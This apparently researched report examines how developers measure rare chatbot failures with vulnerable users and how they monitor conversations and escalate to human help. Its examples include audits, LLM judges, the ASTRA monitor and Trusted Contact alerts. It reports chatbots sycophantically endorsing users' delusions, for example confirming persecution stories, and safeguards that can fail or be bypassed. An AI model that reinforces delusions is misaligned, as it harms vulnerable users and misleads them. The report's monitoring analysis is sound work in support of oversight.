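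They suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias. If 0.1% of conversations were about suicide, it would take a billion random conversations to collect a million of them. Testing on that million could therefore measure a failure that occurs only in conversations about suicide at an overall rate 1,000 times lower than a random sample of the same size could. But a developer has to know which kinds of conversation are risky, and sampling conversations about suicide would miss the one about Ruth's soup recipe.

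### When the judge makes more mistakes than the chatbot

All these methods depend on something that recognises failures. Suppose that a chatbot fails in 1 reply out of 100,000, and an LLM judge catches every failure but also flags 1 in 1,000 safe replies by mistake. In a million replies, there would be:

| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 10 |
| Safe replies | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

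The judge would report a failure rate of about 1 in 990, roughly 100 times too high. If an update doubled the real failures, the expected number of flags would rise from 1,010 to 1,020, but the number of false alarms typically varies by chance by about 32 in either direction.

Subtracting the expected false alarms works only if the developer knows the judge's false-alarm rate extremely precisely. 100 million replies would contain 1,000 failures and produce about 100,000 false alarms. If the judge's real false-alarm rate were 1.01 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the extra false alarms would equal all the real failures. Importance sampling does not help, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the target's replies, whether or not the judge is right.

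Clinicians could review all 1,010 flagged replies, but they would also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed just 1% of the false alarms, they would double the apparent number of failures. In the studies of simulated patients, clinicians disagreed far more often than that on difficult cases. Several clinicians could discuss each reply before deciding, which is feasible for ten or twenty doubtful cases but not for a million.

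Reviewing flagged replies also leaves out the failures the judge missed. Developers could estimate how many there are by mixing known failures into the sample and counting how many the judge catches, although the known ones may be easier to recognise.

### From single prompts to a relationship

The forecasting and sampling methods mostly treat each prompt as fixed before the model answers. In a care relationship, the next prompt depends on the last reply. If a new model agrees slightly more readily that Martin's colleagues are reading his email, he will write something more certain the next evening, and the new model will receive a prompt that is not in the old model's logs.

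OpenAI's simulation includes earlier turns, but the old model wrote the replies in them. The simulation can therefore measure how a new model continues Martin's existing conversation, but not where the new model would have led him over three months. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments. They also found that the largest errors came much more from technical differences between the simulation and the real product than from differences between old and new conversations. These findings are reassuring about the average rate of bad replies, but they don't show whether the simulation would miss slow drift, because the grader labelled only the final reply.

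*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes sessions that become unsafe even though every turn passes its own check. Each prompt's failure probability could be close to zero there, so a forecast based on single prompts would miss these failures. The judge would have to grade whole conversations, and in a care relationship it might also need the stored notes from earlier sessions.

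Safety guarantees for single replies also weaken over long conversations. If each reply has a proven 99.9% chance of being safe, the guaranteed chance that 1,000 replies are all safe is only about 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives tighter guarantees from how conversations move between topics or states, but its experiments test the safety of language models in general, not in care relationships.

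Angell and colleagues propose extending importance sampling to conversations, with a language model playing the user. The weight for a whole conversation would be the product of the ratios t(x)/q(x) for all its replies. They did not test this, and in long conversations a few very large weights could determine the result. If the ratio at each turn were equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, the two models would be only mildly mismatched. Even so, by a standard approximation, 10,000 weighted conversations would contain about as much information as 1,070 ordinary ones after ten turns, and little more than one after 40. Using the failure-prone model for only a few turns would reduce this problem, but researchers would have to guess which turns matter.

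No study published by early October 2026 appears to have applied extreme-value forecasting or importance sampling to long care conversations. Even recent care tests count failures directly. For example, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses an LLM judge to label every turn in 20-turn simulated crises. This gives failure rates for those crises but not for rarer events outside them.

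The existing methods could help at single moments that developers know to be dangerous. A developer could take real conversations up to the message in which a user rejects a crisis line, then use importance sampling to compare how often two versions of the chatbot give a harmful next reply. Estimating drift would take far more computation. To measure failure probabilities of around 1 in 100 with any precision, a developer might run each 40-turn conversation 1,000 times. Doing this for 1,000 simulated patients would take 40 million chatbot replies, and the forecast would still apply only to people who behave like the simulated patients.

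## Finding failures in real conversations

Forecasts from simulated patients hold only for users who resemble them, so developers also have to look for failures in real use. A live monitor checks conversations as they happen, while there is still time to show a crisis number or alert someone. A deployment audit later reviews a sample of conversations and can reveal problems that both the chatbot and the monitor missed. In either case, there are far too many conversations for people to read, and nearly all are harmless.

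### From a million conversations to a few clinicians

The usual solution is a series of filters. In Ash, Slingshot's therapy chatbot, a fast program converts each message into numbers that represent its meaning and uses them to flag possible danger. Slingshot tuned this program to miss as little as possible, so it raises many false alarms. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages to remove false alarms. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. Clinicians are too slow to take part, so they read a selection of conversations afterwards to check how well the software worked.

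Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a filter flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. Suppose a filter with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity checks a million conversations, and 0.15% of them involve someone at risk:

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,500 | 1,425 | 75 |
| Not at risk | 998,500 | 9,985 | 988,515 |

The positive predictive value is 1,425 ÷ (1,425 + 9,985), or 12.5%. Seven out of eight flags are false alarms, even though the filter is right about 99% of all conversations. With the same filter, the value depends heavily on the base rate:

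| Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.15% | 12.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

Suppose a slower check then reviews the conversations flagged in the first example, keeping 90% of the real cases and discarding 95% of the false alarms. This would leave 1,283 real cases and 499 false alarms, a positive predictive value of 72%. At five minutes each, clinicians could read these in about 150 hours, compared with 950 hours for everything the first filter flagged. But the second check would also discard 142 real cases, bringing the total missed to 217. In practice it might do worse, because the false alarms that reach it are those that look most like real danger, such as a novelist drafting the thoughts of a suicidal narrator.

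What counts as a false alarm depends on the purpose of the system. Anthropic designed the detection system for its assistant Claude to show a banner in response to fiction about suicide and to people worried about someone else, as well as to users who may be suicidal themselves. This is sensible because an unnecessary banner does a novelist little harm, but counting banners would greatly overstate the number of users in danger.

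Ash's classifier checks only what the user writes, so it can detect distress but not a bad reply. A similar classifier might flag Ruth's message that she could not see the point of going on, which her assistant handled well. It would almost certainly not flag her mention of tight shoes, and it could not flag the soup recipe, because the assistant wrote it.

### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

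The three false negatives that Insel counted come from Slingshot's audit of the classifier and the chatbot's replies. The company randomly drew 10,000 sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, each with at least three messages and all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An LLM judge checked every session four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Two psychologists then read sessions that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements.

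In September, one flag in four runs was enough to send a session to the psychologists. This produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so in December Slingshot required three flags out of four. If the runs are independent, the change has very different effects on different kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | Chance of a flag in one run | Chance of review, September rule | Chance of review, December rule |
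|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious risk | 95% | almost 100% | 99% |
| Subtle risk | 50% | 94% | 31% |
| Harmless | 5% | 19% | 0.05% |

With these invented probabilities for one run, the stricter rule would eliminate nearly all the false alarms and keep nearly all the obvious cases. But it would miss more of the subtle cases, which an audit is most useful for finding.

The judge flagged 800 sessions in all. Of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, the three in which the chatbot gave no crisis resources all involved self-injury without suicidal intent. There are several ways to turn three failures into a rate:

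| Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ÷ 20,000 | 0.015% | Known failures as a share of all sampled sessions |
| 3 ÷ 800 | 0.38% | Known failures as a share of sessions the judge flagged |
| 3 ÷ 80 | 3.75% | How often the chatbot also failed when the classifier missed a confirmed case |

The result for all 20,000 sessions is a minimum, because it counts every unread session as fine. The 0.38% depends on how readily the judge flags sessions. If it had flagged another 800 harmless ones, the rate would have halved without any change in Ash. The 3.75% is the most useful of the three for judging whether the chatbot is a good backup for the classifier, but with so few cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 11%.

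The main uncertainty concerns the 19,200 sessions that the judge did not flag, which the psychologists' routine review did not cover. As a partial check, clinicians read 600 sessions drawn at random from the full 20,000, without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. They found six with real risk, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless sessions.

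By the rule of three, finding no failures in 600 sessions means a failure rate of at most 0.5%, which would still allow 100 failures in the 20,000 sessions. To show that the rate among unflagged sessions is below 1 in 1,000, clinicians would have to read about 3,000 of them at random and find no failures. Even then, up to 19 failures could remain among the 19,200 unflagged sessions.

The random sample also allows a rough estimate of how much the classifier missed. Six of the 600 sessions involved real risk, which is 1%, or about 200 sessions out of 20,000. If the classifier missed at least 80 of those, it caught at most about 60%. An estimate based on six cases is very rough, and the true number could be as high as 430, but even then the classifier would have missed nearly one in five. Ash's good overall result therefore depended heavily on the chatbot's own replies, which a new version of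 the model could change.

Slingshot employs four of the audit's six authors and has funded research by a fifth. The counts may still be accurate, and the company deserves credit for publishing its failures, but no outsider can reread the conversations to check them. People who agree to share their data may also differ from those who refuse, for example by trusting the company more or being less distressed.

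The audit covered only suicide and self-injury. According to the paper, delusions, mania, substance use and eating disorders would each need a new judge prompt and a separate check by clinicians. The audit also counted a session as safe if the user received crisis resources from the chatbot or the banner, whatever else the chatbot wrote. A session in which the chatbot gave Martin a helpline number and then agreed that his colleagues were spying on him would have counted as safe. Each session was also judged separately from the others.

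### Counting people in distress

The best-known figures on how many users may be in danger come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

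OpenAI made these estimates by writing detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, having outside clinicians review the guides, and using them to analyse real conversations. It calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour change. Some people are counted in more than one row.

The share of users (0.15%) includes only people who show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The 0.15% therefore leaves out people who only hint at suicide, even though tests with simulated patients suggest that chatbots most often overlook hints.

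As with rare failures, a detector's own errors can distort these estimates, so the share of users it flags has to be corrected:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of true cases and flags 0.07% of all users. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 healthy users, the true share of cases is about 0.075%. If it wrongly flags one in 2,000, the true share is 0.025%, a third as much, even though the detector is right about more than 99.9% of healthy users in both scenarios. OpenAI acknowledges this problem but did not publish its detectors' error rates with its estimates, so readers can't correct for them.

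A weekly figure also understates how many people are affected over a longer period. Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies the 0.15% to 900 million users and gets 1.35 million people a week. If affected users showed such signs in an average of four weeks a year, about 17.5 million different people would be affected over the year. The weekly figure is higher than the earlier 1.2 million only because the number of users grew, since the percentage is still the one from October 2025.

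These figures count users in distress, not failures by ChatGPT. They include a suicidal user who receives an excellent reply but omit someone who gets dangerous advice about heart failure. The only result OpenAI reported on failures was a 65% to 80% reduction, after an update, in replies that fell short of its standards. It did not give the rate before or after. A 65% reduction would leave 3.5% of replies to suicidal users inadequate if the original rate was 10%, but 0.35% if it was 1%.

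Figures that OpenAI published later allow a very rough estimate. In its deployment simulation study, 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide. In 2025, about 50 in every 100,000 messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts. If all the unsafe replies answered such messages, about 7% of those messages would have received one. The figures come from different periods and graders, and some unsafe replies probably followed messages with no visible sign of risk, so the 7% could easily be several times too high or too low.

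OpenAI's newest published numbers measure failures in simulated conversations, so they don't update the prevalence estimates. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports the company's claim that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It reports severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and signs that the user was severely vulnerable in about one in 300. In some conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as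 "CONFIRMED".

Even so, they measured mainly the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user believed or did afterwards. The rates are also not comparable with OpenAI's, because the definitions differ and a person can have many conversations in a week. One in 300 conversations is about twice 0.15%, but for these reasons it doesn't show that Claude's users are twice as troubled.

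Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Martin, for example, would probably have rated the reply that told him to trust his instincts highly. A company that looked for failures only in conversations users disliked would therefore miss many of the worst ones.

Developers can also use real conversations to test whether a new model would recover from an old model's mistakes. Anthropic took conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles that users had shared through its feedback button, and had newer models continue them from the middle. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. In a similar test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, but Anthropic had not selected those conversations for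 bad replies, so some may have contained little to correct. These models are now out of date, but the method is still useful because it directly tests the self-reinforcing pattern that Mehta and colleagues found in delusional conversations.

### A monitor that reads both sides

Few researchers have tested whether software can detect a chatbot's failures as well as it detects a user's distress. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of ASTRA, a monitor developed at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. ASTRA works separately from the chatbot. It gives a language model an entire conversation and definitions of eight kinds of risk, four in the user's behaviour and four in the chatbot's.

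Three clinicians wrote 100 transcripts for the test. About half had 15 to 30 turns and half had 31 to 60. Some of the signs of danger were subtle, such as a user describing life as pointless. Two people then labelled each transcript, and a third settled disagreements.

ASTRA identified every transcript in which the user showed signs of self-harm, with no false alarms, but existing classifiers already perform this task. It was worse at detecting chatbots that encouraged self-harm or responded poorly to it, with a sensitivity of 74%. The published figures imply that it found 17 of 23 such transcripts. It also missed about a third of the cases where the chatbot was rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate.

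The perfect score does not show how ASTRA would perform on real traffic. Only 79 transcripts had no signs of self-harm in the user's messages, so ASTRA's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.6%. At a base rate of 0.15%, that would mean about 30 false alarms for every real case. The human raters also used the same written definitions as ASTRA, so the test would not reveal dangers that the definitions left out.

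Szoke and colleagues argue for a separate monitor because a chatbot's internal safeguards can fail or be bypassed. ASTRA is only partly separate, since it runs on GPT-5. If it monitored a chatbot based on the same model, both might make the same mistake about a message. A monitor built on another company's model would reduce this risk, but confirming that would require comparing the monitor's and chatbot's errors on the same conversations.

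### Following one person over weeks

Many safeguards respond to one message at a time. In September 2025 OpenAI began switching ChatGPT to a more careful model when a conversation became sensitive. Willison (2025) quotes the head of ChatGPT as saying that the switch happens "on a per-message basis". This works when a user makes an explicit statement, but a user in gradual decline may never make one.

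Evidence from several weeks can be much stronger than any single message. Suppose remarks about being a burden are three times as likely to appear in a week's conversations with someone at risk as with someone who is not. If 0.15% of people are at risk, one such week raises the probability that a person is at risk to only 0.45%, which is too low to justify an alert. If each week counts as independent evidence, four such weeks raise it to 11% and six to 52%.

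One person's weeks of conversation are often not independent. Someone who has always spoken about herself in a worrying way would produce six worrying weeks in a row without getting any worse. A monitor should therefore look for changes from a person's usual behaviour, such as when a user stops mentioning her friends. This requires a long record, and the first weeks of use provide little to compare with.

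Simply adding up the flags on single messages does not work. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, a rule that treats any flagged message as a sign of risk would each month wrongly mark about 26% of the users who send 300 messages. It would be most likely to mark the heaviest users, whether or not they were ill.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. A model trained for this task writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The notes could prevent cases where ordinary memory records that a user is looking for a job but omits that they mentioned wanting to die.

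In the company's own tests across several conversations, the update increased safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 39% increase could mean going from 50% safe to about 70%, or from 70% to 97%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A note that wrongly records a suicide attempt could affect ChatGPT's replies long after the conversation that produced it.

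Safety summaries currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They would not track Martin's growing suspicion of his colleagues unless he threatened someone, and they would not link Ruth's weight gain to her heart failure. No independent study published by early October 2026 appears to have compared message-level and user-level monitoring on the same people, so it is unclear how many more cases user-level monitoring would find.

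A recent test of ChatGPT's version for teenagers suggests that alerts to parents may also depend on a long record of conversations. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media created more than a dozen accounts and held conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Alerts often came late or not at all, and only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, but none produced a timely alert.

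The test is too small to show how the alerts work internally. If the alerts depend on weeks of history, they would be too slow for a new user in immediate danger. User-level monitoring should therefore supplement a fast check of single messages.

### The cost in privacy

Hawaii Public Radio reported on Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. For months she had confided in ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist called Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Her mother learned of the conversations, which ran to nearly 1,800 pages, only months after her death.

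The chat history may be the only evidence that someone like Rottenberg is in danger, which is a strong argument for monitoring it. But she may have confided in a chatbot because she believed nobody else would find out. Users who expect someone to read their messages may say less, or switch to a service that doesn't monitor them. Monitoring would then miss more people in danger, who would also have one fewer place to talk.

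A program can display a crisis banner without anyone reading the conversation. Human review is more intrusive, especially when the base rate is low. In the example of a million conversations, clinicians who read every flagged conversation would see 9,985 from people who were not at risk. The slower check would reduce that to 499, so better filtering protects privacy as well as saving time.

However, the 75 missed cases are scattered among 988,590 unflagged conversations, so a clinician would have to read about 13,000 randomly chosen private conversations to expect to find one. Auditors can do better by reading more of the conversations that the filter nearly flagged, but they still need some random ones to catch dangers that it misses entirely.

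Removing names makes an audit less intrusive, but it also prevents reviewers from helping the person whose conversation revealed a failure. Slingshot's researchers could not identify users from their data, so a psychologist who found a missed case had no way to contact the person. Such an audit can still help future users.

Sharma and colleagues used software that describes patterns across many conversations, so researchers do not have to read individual ones. But privacy restrictions limited them to analysing each transcript separately. They could find a conversation in which Claude endorsed a delusion, but could not trace how that user's first mild suspicion had grown into the delusion over three months. Studying drift requires linking a person's sessions, and the linked record reveals far more about that person than any one conversation. Chat histories donated by volunteers, like those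 in the studies by Min and colleagues and by Moore and colleagues, partly avoid this privacy problem, but they come from small, self-selected groups.

Privacy only partly explains why outsiders know so little. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) attributes much of the gap to deliberate secrecy by technology companies. A company could let independent researchers choose the criteria and run the analysis on its own computers, and release only the totals. Clinicians could then check a random sample of conversations from users who had agreed to it. This check would be easiest with a purpose-built system, because its provider can ask patients for consent when they sign up. The provider of a general-purpose assistant would have to ask every user, including people who use it only for spreadsheets now but might confide in it a year later.

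## From a warning sign to human help

Detecting danger helps nobody until someone acts on it. Escalation means moving a user from the chatbot toward human help, and it ranges from a more careful reply to a police officer at the door. The steps usually come in this order, though no service uses all of them every time:

| Step | Who acts | How fast | What it then depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | The chatbot | Seconds | The user taking the advice |
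| Crisis line on the screen | The chatbot or separate software | Seconds | The user getting in touch |
| Safer model or mode | Software | Seconds | The new model replying well |
| Human reviewer | Company staff | An hour or two at best | Having someone to pass the case to |
| Trusted contact or parent | A friend or relative | Whenever they see the message | Their knowing what to do |
| Clinician | The user's care provider | Hours to days | The provider knowing who the user is |
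| Emergency services | Police or an ambulance crew | Minutes to hours | Someone knowing where the user is |

In the first three steps, the user decides whether to seek help. From the fourth step on, another person learns what the user wrote, and most of the dispute over escalation is about when that should happen.

### What software can do alone

Chatbots' replies to people in distress have improved. Digital Trends mentions two independent studies, one finding that GPT-5.2 was much safer than GPT-4o and the other that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage dependence. Both studies looked at the chatbots' replies, so they don't show whether more users got help.

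Chatbots still sometimes fail to mention help at all. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* describes a test by the AI company Scale AI, for which 19 clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 realistic dialogues. In about 35% of the dialogues, the 25 models recognised the distress but offered no useful resource, such as a crisis line. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots nearly always recommended outside help at first, but they used the same scripted user in every conversation. Scale AI's dialogues were more varied, and the models did worse in the longer ones.

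Displaying a crisis line is the most common safeguard, but there is almost no evidence on how many users contact one. A representative of Crisis Text Line, a US charity that offers support by text message, told TIME that people who learned of the service through chatbots have got in touch, according to UA.News. She did not say what share of the people shown the number did so. If 1,000 people had, that would be 1% of 100,000 users shown the number, but 0.01% of 10 million.

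A company could fairly easily measure which of two banners leads more people to contact a crisis service. It would randomly show users one of the banners, each with a different word to text to the service. The service would count the messages containing each word and report only the totals, so the company wouldn't learn who sent them.

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a guide for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that some people avoid crisis lines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. Others don't know the lines exist. A banner can tell people about the lines, but to address the fear, the chatbot would have to ask what the user is afraid of and explain honestly what happens on a call, including that some crisis lines may contact the police if they think someone is in imminent danger.

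Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that chatbots might act as "gatekeepers", a term from a suicide-prevention method called Question, Persuade, Refer. In this method, ordinary people learn to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help, and refer them to it. A chatbot that only shows a crisis line number skips the first two steps.

Switching to a safer model or mode can improve the next reply, but no published study has isolated its effect on users. OpenAI makes this switch in sensitive ChatGPT conversations. One research chatbot in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues switched from its language model to prewritten replies with crisis lines when it detected suicide risk. This prevents the model from generating a dangerous reply, but the sudden change of tone may feel like a rejection.

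### Who else finds out

Most general-purpose assistants stop there. Saltz and Leibowicz reviewed company policies as of February 2026 and knew of no company that connected a suicidal user directly to a human or called the police about self-harm, although some cases could go to human reviewers. OpenAI has since added a way to notify a friend. The entries for Claude and Gemini below date from that review:

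| Service | What happens to the user | Outsiders who may find out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Changed reply, crisis line, sometimes a safer model | A trusted contact, or a teenager's linked parent |
| Claude | Banner with crisis resources | None known |
| Gemini | Company policy is to redirect to crisis resources and not continue | None known |
| Limbic Care, in NHS group therapy | Continues alongside treatment | Supervising clinicians |
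| Clare, a purpose-built system | Crisis services, and the app blocks further use | Human moderators |

Character.AI has mainly restricted access, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18. The restriction reduces teenagers' exposure to a companion chatbot but does not connect a teenager in crisis with someone who can help.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the most developed system on a general-purpose assistant. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects possible talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, and if they also see a serious concern, the contact gets an email, text message or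 app notification. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour but has not published how often it meets that target.

The warning gives the user a chance to speak to the friend first. But users can remove a contact at any time, and OpenAI does not explain what happens if someone removes the contact between the warning and the alert. A person can also move from distress to acute danger, or back again, within a single conversation, so even an hour's delay may be too long.

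According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend*, the alert says that the user may be going through a difficult time and encourages the contact to check in. The contact can learn that the user discussed suicide but does not receive a transcript. This protects privacy, but if Ruth's sister received such an alert, she would not know whether to ring in the morning or drive over that night. A rough indication of urgency would help her without revealing what Ruth wrote.

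The bigger problem may be that few people have named a contact. NPR (2026) found that ChatGPT did not mention the feature when a new user signed up. When she asked about it in voice mode, where the feature doesn't work, ChatGPT said she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI described adoption as "good" but gave no numbers. It also told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest adding a contact when it detects suicidal thoughts, but by then the user is already in crisis.

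A calculation shows how much enrolment matters. Suppose that 1,000 users are in serious danger. Five per cent have a contact, the software detects 80% of cases, reviewers confirm 90% of those, and 60% of contacts see the message in time:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.60 = about 22 people

Perfect detection would raise this to only 27. If OpenAI offered the feature to everyone at sign-up and 40% accepted, alerts would reach about 173 people with no improvement in the software. These percentages are invented, but any system that people must join in advance is limited by how many join.

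Suicide prevention experts who spoke to NPR disagreed about who would name a contact. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside runs peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, and members had asked in focus groups to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that suicidal people often believe they are a burden to others. Someone who has never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may therefore be reluctant to name a contact. Both may be right, in which case the feature will work best for people who already have some support.

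A trusted contact can also be the wrong person. A user may name a partner who later becomes abusive, or a friend who panics. For Martin, who thinks his colleagues are reading his email, an alert to his wife could look like proof that she is part of the plot. He probably wouldn't trigger an alert anyway, and Ruth's swollen ankles wouldn't either, because Trusted Contact covers only self-harm.

For teenagers, a linked parent plays this role. The choice may be harder for a teenager than for an adult, because the parent may be part of the problem. The alerts that Common Sense Media tested often came late or not at all. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought it might be reasonable to call the authorities when a young person is seriously discussing suicide and the parents can't be reached.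 In November 2025 the company had no written policy on this.

### Clinicians and police

A clinician, especially one who already treats the user, can do more than a friend. Purpose-built systems have an advantage because they can collect a phone number, address and consent at sign-up. In a warm handoff, one health care provider personally connects a patient to the next instead of just passing on a number. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression or anxiety. The benefit may come from the human relationship, so a chatbot that opens a call to a counsellor might not have the same effect.

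The best measurements of alerts and responses come from a pilot of Spring Health's chatbot. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, gave 125 adults with at least mild anxiety or depression access to it for two weeks. A classifier checked conversations in real time, and the company had made it very sensitive because the chatbot was new. It triggered alerts for 10 people, or 8%:

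| Reason for the alert | People | What clinicians found |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm to self | 5 | Worries about death during panic attacks or about loved ones, or risk factors such as feeling like a burden |
| Possible harm to others | 2 | Hypothetical situations or nonviolent behaviour by someone else |
| Possible harm from others | 3 | Ordinary conflicts or precautionary concerns |

Clinicians reviewed each of the ten alerts within two hours, and no alert met the threshold for a phone call. With so few alerts, the true share needing a call could still be as high as 26%. The pilot shows that a small team can respond quickly, but not whether responding helps, because nobody needed to be called. The published results cover only flagged conversations, so they don't show whether the classifier missed anyone.

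The researchers, who worked for the company, had excluded anyone who reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks. The Therabot trial also excluded suicidal people, yet staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns among 106 users. That trial was longer and used a different threshold, so the two results are hard to compare. Still, people can become suicidal after they pass a screening test.

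Most of the purpose-built systems that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed had no human monitoring during use, so a purpose-built system is not necessarily better at escalation. Clare has moderators, but its policy is to block the app when it detects danger, which removes one source of support before anyone has confirmed that the user has another.

Police or an ambulance can reach someone who won't or can't ask for help, but they also have the greatest power to do harm. Saltz and Leibowicz report concerns about emergency intervention without the person's agreement, especially for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. The chatbot company may not know where the user is, and an old address could send officers to the wrong home.

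In August 2025 OpenAI said it might report imminent threats to other people but was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports the company's later claim that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about one for every 4.5 million of its 900 million weekly users. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell what the referrals concerned, how many were justified, or what the police did.

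The company also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user fixates on violence. This could stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous help, but if the user is delusional and talks to nobody else, it could also remove the last place where warning signs would appear.

### How many reviewers it takes

Human review can require a large staff. In the earlier example, the 11,410 conversations flagged out of a million took about 950 hours to read at five minutes each. If each reviewer can read for 30 hours a week, a company with a million conversations a week needs 32 reviewers, and one with a million a day needs about 220. A second filter would reduce these teams to about 5 and 35 people, but more cases would be missed.

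Responding quickly requires still more reviewers. At a million conversations a day, about 475 flags arrive in an average hour, and 40 reviewers working at the same time can handle 480. If the number of flags rises by half for four hours late in the evening, the backlog grows by about 230 an hour, and someone whose conversation is flagged at the end of that period waits nearly two hours. To keep up, the company would need 60 reviewers on duty at the time of day when staff are hardest to find.

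If 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, spending five minutes reading one conversation from each would take 112,500 hours. That would require 3,750 reviewers working 30 hours a week, and false alarms would add to the work. OpenAI calls its Trusted Contact reviewers a small team, so they presumably never see most of these users' conversations. The company may set a much higher threshold for review, or few users may have named a contact.

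At the pilot's alert rate, a service with 100,000 similar users would get 8,000 alerts in two weeks and need about 11 reviewers. If the results were the same as in the pilot, the reviewers would spend all their time on false alarms. People who see hundreds of false alarms in a row may start to miss the real ones.

Five minutes may not be enough either. In that time a reviewer can read a short session, but not the months of conversation that would show whether a worrying remark is new. Olisaeloka and colleagues say that reviewing every message, as staff did in the Therabot trial, is unlikely to work outside a study. They favour software that selects the riskiest conversations for people to read.

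### When should someone step in?

One side of the dispute points to missed cases such as those of Sophie Rottenberg and, according to her mother's lawsuit, Alice Carrier, who both confided in ChatGPT while no human knew of their suicidal thoughts. If only the software has information that could save someone's life, a company that does nothing seems negligent. On this view, false alarms are acceptable because an awkward phone call does much less damage than a death.

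In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, the law scholar Jess Miers and the law student Ray Yeh argue the opposite. Some people avoid professional help because they fear forced intervention or, in jobs such as aviation, losing their certification. They may talk openly to a chatbot because less is at stake. But no company can prevent every suicide, Miers and Yeh argue. If courts hold companies liable for conversations later linked to one, companies will protect themselves by pushing crisis lines at the first sign of distress or ending the chat. Users will then stop confiding in the chatbot or move to places with less support. Miers and Yeh want lawmakers to consider shielding companies from some of this liability and to avoid anything like the reporting duties that deter people from seeing therapists.

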